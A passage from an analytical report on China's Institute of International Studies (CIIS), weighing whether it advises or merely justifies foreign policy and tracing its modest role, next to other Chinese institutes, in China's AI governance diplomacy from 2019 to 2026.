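Track II dialogue can bring information back to the government as well as send it out. It also lets the government test a policy idea and, if foreigners react badly, drop it without embarrassment because it was never formally proposed. According to Shambaugh, the scholars also hope that the foreigners they know will influence their own governments. He compared this to the old stratagem of "using barbarians to control barbarians".

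Chen Bo's visit to Belgrade in October 2025 is a recent example of such contacts, though it was only partly Track II because Chen met a serving politician, the deputy speaker Marina Ragus. Chen had previously been posted to Serbia, and the choice of destination shows one advantage of having former diplomats run the institute, which is that they already know people abroad. It is not publicly known whether the delegation carried a message or what it reported to the ministry afterwards.

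### Advising or justifying

Observers have two views of what institutes like CIIS mainly do. The first is that they advise the government and their writing gives early signs of policy. Shambaugh took this view in 2002, when he called their journals "early warning indicators" of policies to come.

The ministry still says it wants advice from CIIS. Wang Yi visited the institute in December 2021, the year of its 65th anniversary, and praised its "political advice" as well as its work on theory and communication. He said it should be an "incubator" of foreign policy and a "vanguard" of public diplomacy, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *State Councilor and Foreign Minister Wang Yi Inspects Xi Jinping Thought* (2021). He also visited the centre that day and asked its staff to be firm believers, develop the theory, apply it in studying international issues and communicate it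 abroad. The ministry apparently expects policy ideas from the institute and explanation from the centre, even though the same people run both. However, compliments are normal on an anniversary visit, and the ministry named no policy that had begun at CIIS.

The second view is that under Xi the institutes mainly justify decisions that others have made. *Decoding Chinese Politics*, a guide by the China centre of the New York-based Asia Society, supports this indirectly. It describes the Foreign Ministry as "more of an implementer of policy than a designer of it", especially now that Xi's doctrine is the official creed. If that is right, the ministry could listen closely to CIIS and the institute would still have little effect on the main lines of policy.

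Krivokhizh and Soboleva (2025) count think tanks, alongside mass media, social media and international forums, among the channels that carry "strategic narratives", the stories a state tells about itself and the world. They also note China's concern about reaching foreign audiences in a media environment that the West still dominates. An institute that publishes in English and meets foreign scholars is an obvious way to reach those audiences.

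The dates also favour the second view. The blue book came out seven months after the speech it resembles, and the article and the report on civilizations both followed Xi's announcement. In Shambaugh's main example of an early warning, the journals printed the criticism of the United States before the government did. None of the recent CIIS publications discussed here preceded the government in this way.

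The two views are easier to reconcile when it comes to the details of policy. Xi's initiatives are broad, and somebody has to work out which projects, partners and meetings should carry them out. CIIS researchers could have real influence over those choices while praising the initiative in public, though not over whether to adopt it.

The internal reports might show whether this happens. An analyst who thought a policy was failing would be much more likely to say so in a paper for officials than in the blue book, so the uniformity of the published work does not prove that the private advice is equally uniform. The public does not know how many of these reports CIIS writes, who reads them, or how often they recommend something the ministry has not already decided to do.

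## The institute's part in China's AI diplomacy

China's leaders adopted a general position on artificial intelligence (AI) only in 2023, so the country's think tanks had some years to offer ideas before then. There is little public record of CIIS's work on AI, and much of the visible work came from other institutions.

Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. According to Lingua Sinica's *AI Engagement Activity*, it presents China as the champion of developing countries against technology standards dominated by the West. A Global AI Governance Action Plan followed on 26 July 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *Why China's AI initiative is critically important* (Simon, 2025) recounts that Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), at a conference in Shanghai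 that month. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan but no major Western economy, signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai. WAICO may not be operating yet. On 26 August the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, still wrote of promoting its construction, and it is unclear whether the agreement has entered into force.

### What CIIS researchers have done

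The clearest example of CIIS staff writing on AI is an article by Yuan Sha, an associate research fellow in the department for American studies. China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, published it on 16 August 2024. Yuan argued that a coordinated effort to rein in AI was crucial given the stakes, and that China and the United States should use talks to communicate their concerns, clear up misunderstandings and stop the technology from becoming a new source of tension.

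The two governments later moved in that direction. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden made their first substantive joint statement on AI's national-security risks, as Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalled on China-US Focus in January 2026. In May 2026, the two countries' leaders agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS).

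This evidence is not enough to credit CIIS with either step. Yuan's advice was general, and others had been working on the same problem for longer. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, began a Track II dialogue on AI and international security in October 2019 and have held 14 rounds.

CPIFA, another arm of the Foreign Ministry, led the Track II talks on AI that the ministry's network held with Americans, even though Shambaugh reported that the ministry had made CIIS the key body for such exchanges. Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025) reports that Wang Chao, CPIFA's president, chaired the Chinese delegation on 28 February 2025. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, took part as an adviser to CPIFA. CIIS researchers may have joined some of these meetings.

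These talks can matter to policy. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes its dialogue with Tsinghua as a place to explore new issues before governments have fully worked out their positions. Brookings has an interest in presenting its own dialogue as useful. But if the description is right, a university centre had the kind of early chance to influence policy that a ministry think tank might hope for.

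CIIS was also missing from some of the state media's coverage of the World AI Conference in July 2026. For *Beyond competition* (2026), Global Times interviewed three professors, from East China Normal University, Xinjiang University and a French business school. The French professor, Herve Azoulay, praised China's offer of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. Xinhua interviewed the head of a digital-economy academy in Singapore, who said that a few countries or companies should not decide how the world governs AI. Editors may have wanted foreign voices, and CIIS researchers may have commented elsewhere.

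### Cai Cuihong's article in the institute's journal

The most substantial text on AI published under the institute's name is by an outsider, Cai Cuihong, a professor of international relations at Fudan University. *Global AI Governance* (Cai, 2025), a 30-page article in that year's fourth issue of *China International Studies*, surveys how countries are trying to regulate AI and argues for China's approach.

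Cai's argument, as summarized in the abstract, begins with AI's spread into the economy, government and national security. International rules are developing quickly in response, but they are fragmented. The United States, the European Union and China follow different principles, use different regulatory tools and have different strategic aims. Technology companies and technical standards bodies also act as "quasi-governance actors", so states no longer hold all the power over the rules.

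Cai then says that the Global South, a loose term for developing countries, has little say in setting the agenda or the rules and lacks access to the technology. These disadvantages reinforce one another, since a country without computing power or specialists has little to bargain with. Cai presents China's approach as a remedy that balances development with security, combines technological self-reliance with openness, and helps developing countries build their own capacity.

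Most of this is close to the official position.

| Topic | Cai's abstract (August 2025) | Official or Party statements |
|---|---|---|
| International rules | "increasing fragmentation of rules" | Li Qiang criticised a fragmented global regime in July 2025 (Simon) |
| Control of the technology | Capabilities and resources are highly concentrated | Li warned against monopoly (Simon) |
| The Global South | "structurally disadvantaged in agenda-setting, rule-making" and access to technology | All countries should take an equal part in setting agendas and making rules (*People's Daily*, August 2026) |

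Cai lists China among the three powers whose approaches are diverging, which makes China part of the fragmentation, whereas the *People's Daily* treats fragmentation as a problem that China is helping to solve.

Cai's argument has a gap. Training and equipment for poorer countries would help with their weak position, but would not bring Chinese, American and European rules closer together. A separate Chinese-led path, or a new organisation that no major Western economy has joined, might even push those rules further apart. The *People's Daily* answers that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that WAICO would complement it. Whether that works will depend on how far countries outside WAICO accept what it does.

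Critics would also dispute Cai's account of China's motives. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), a commentary on ASPI Strategist, an Australian think tank's website, calls China's efforts largely self-serving and says they are meant to help China catch up on the technology and export illiberal values. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a training programme can help Kenya or Laos and also create customers for Chinese technology.

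The abstract is worded slightly differently for Chinese and English readers. Fudan University's Chinese version describes China as offering an institutional choice different from the Western path, while the English version refers only to "an alternative institutional pathway". A translator may have shortened the phrase to save words, but the milder wording suits the journal's foreign readers.

The dates give little reason to think that the article shaped policy. Fudan dates it to 15 August 2025, almost three weeks after the action plan. Cai had already made a similar case twice. In *Promoting the Construction of a New Paradigm for the Global Good Governance* (2025), published on 24 July, two days before the Shanghai conference opened, Cai complained of fragmented governance and a widening gap between North and South. *Empowering AI governance* (2025) followed in *China Daily* on 5 August.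 Other Chinese scholars had been making the same complaints as the July paper since at least 2023.

The article also does not state an institute position. Cai is deputy director of Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), which opened at the same Shanghai conference with strong support from the city government, according to CGAIG. Cai's department at Fudan is also one of the ministry's "key cooperative" institutes. The article therefore shows what the editors of a CIIS journal were willing to print, and that they got it from a specialist elsewhere in the ministry's network.

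### The arms control association and military AI

The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, one of the institute's affiliates, took up AI much earlier. In 2019 the Stanley Center, an American foundation, published the association's discussion paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* with the label "A Chinese Perspective". The paper begins by defining AI as a branch of computer science whose machines may "mimic, augment, or displace human intelligence".

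The paper appears to belong to a series described in UNODA's *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence*. In 2019, the UN disarmament office, the Stanley Center and the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, organised a workshop and commissioned papers so that officials, companies and researchers could discuss the subject together. The association's contribution was thus partly a way of explaining a Chinese view to foreigners. Two years later, the association's experts joined military researchers at a seminar on the terminology and scenarios of AI and international security (CISS 2021).

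The 2019 paper is more interesting than the other examples because it came out more than two years before the ministry issued its position paper on military AI in December 2021. The association may have helped prepare the ground for the ministry's paper, but there is no evidence that any particular idea passed from one paper to the other.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in its position statement on military AI that countries should not seek absolute military advantage through AI, should keep weapons under human control and should avoid an arms race. The ministry could also have drawn these ideas from other sources, such as the United Nations, where diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014. It is unclear whether CIIS had any part in the association's paper.

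The ministry's Department of Arms Control keeps the published list of China's AI positions, including those on civilian uses. Its deputy head, Li Chijiang, led the Chinese delegation to the third international summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The department is therefore an obvious partner for the association. The ministry also has its own people working on AI, so it may need CIIS less on this subject than on others.

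### How other institutes compare

CICIR has a more visible record on AI than CIIS. It has a separate institute for science, technology and cyber security, whose director, Li Yan, wrote about AI for China-US Focus in December 2025. Neither the 2013 nor the 2019 list of CIIS departments includes one for technology, though CIIS may have added one since.

CICIR, but not CIIS, was also one of the 15 sponsors of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance*, published in November 2024. The report calls existing mechanisms highly fragmented and says developing countries have too weak a voice. Cai gave much the same diagnosis nine months later.

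CIIS's absence from the list of sponsors proves little on its own. SIIS was not a sponsor either, though it had published a full study of international AI rules a year earlier. The report also leaves out military AI, the only part of the subject on which an affiliate of CIIS is known to have published. Sponsorship may depend on who knows the organisers, and the list cannot show who was writing internal reports for the ministry.

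The SIIS study better shows what a foreign-policy institute could do in this field. In *International Rules of Artificial Intelligence*, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2023) accuse the United States, Britain and the Netherlands of trying to monopolise rule-making. They also say that developing countries are in a weak position partly because they lack the motivation and awareness to take part, and that they should "quickly awaken". They are blunter than Cai, who writes of structural disadvantage.

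Lu and colleagues advise China to turn its domestic experience of regulating AI into international rules, and see a chance for it to become a "first mover". The Chinese edition is dated October 2023, the same month as Xi's initiative, so the study could hardly have inspired it. But Lu and colleagues were at least making recommendations while the policy was taking shape, and CIIS has no comparable public study from that time.

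More recent meetings show a similar pattern. Accounts of two Tsinghua events on AI and security, a January forum (CGAIG, 2026) and a July seminar (CISS, 2026), name CICIR and other institutions but not CIIS. Both accounts list only some of the participants, so CIIS researchers may have attended.

Foreigners looking for Chinese partners on AI safety have also had reason to look beyond CIIS. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a paper on which Chinese bodies could work with other countries' AI safety institutes, shortlists five, including two government-backed laboratories and a research institute at Tsinghua, but not CIIS or CICIR. Much of the work is technical, such as testing AI models, and neither institute was set up to do it. China has since acquired a more direct counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers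 Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its emergence a pivotal moment for the country's governance of advanced AI.
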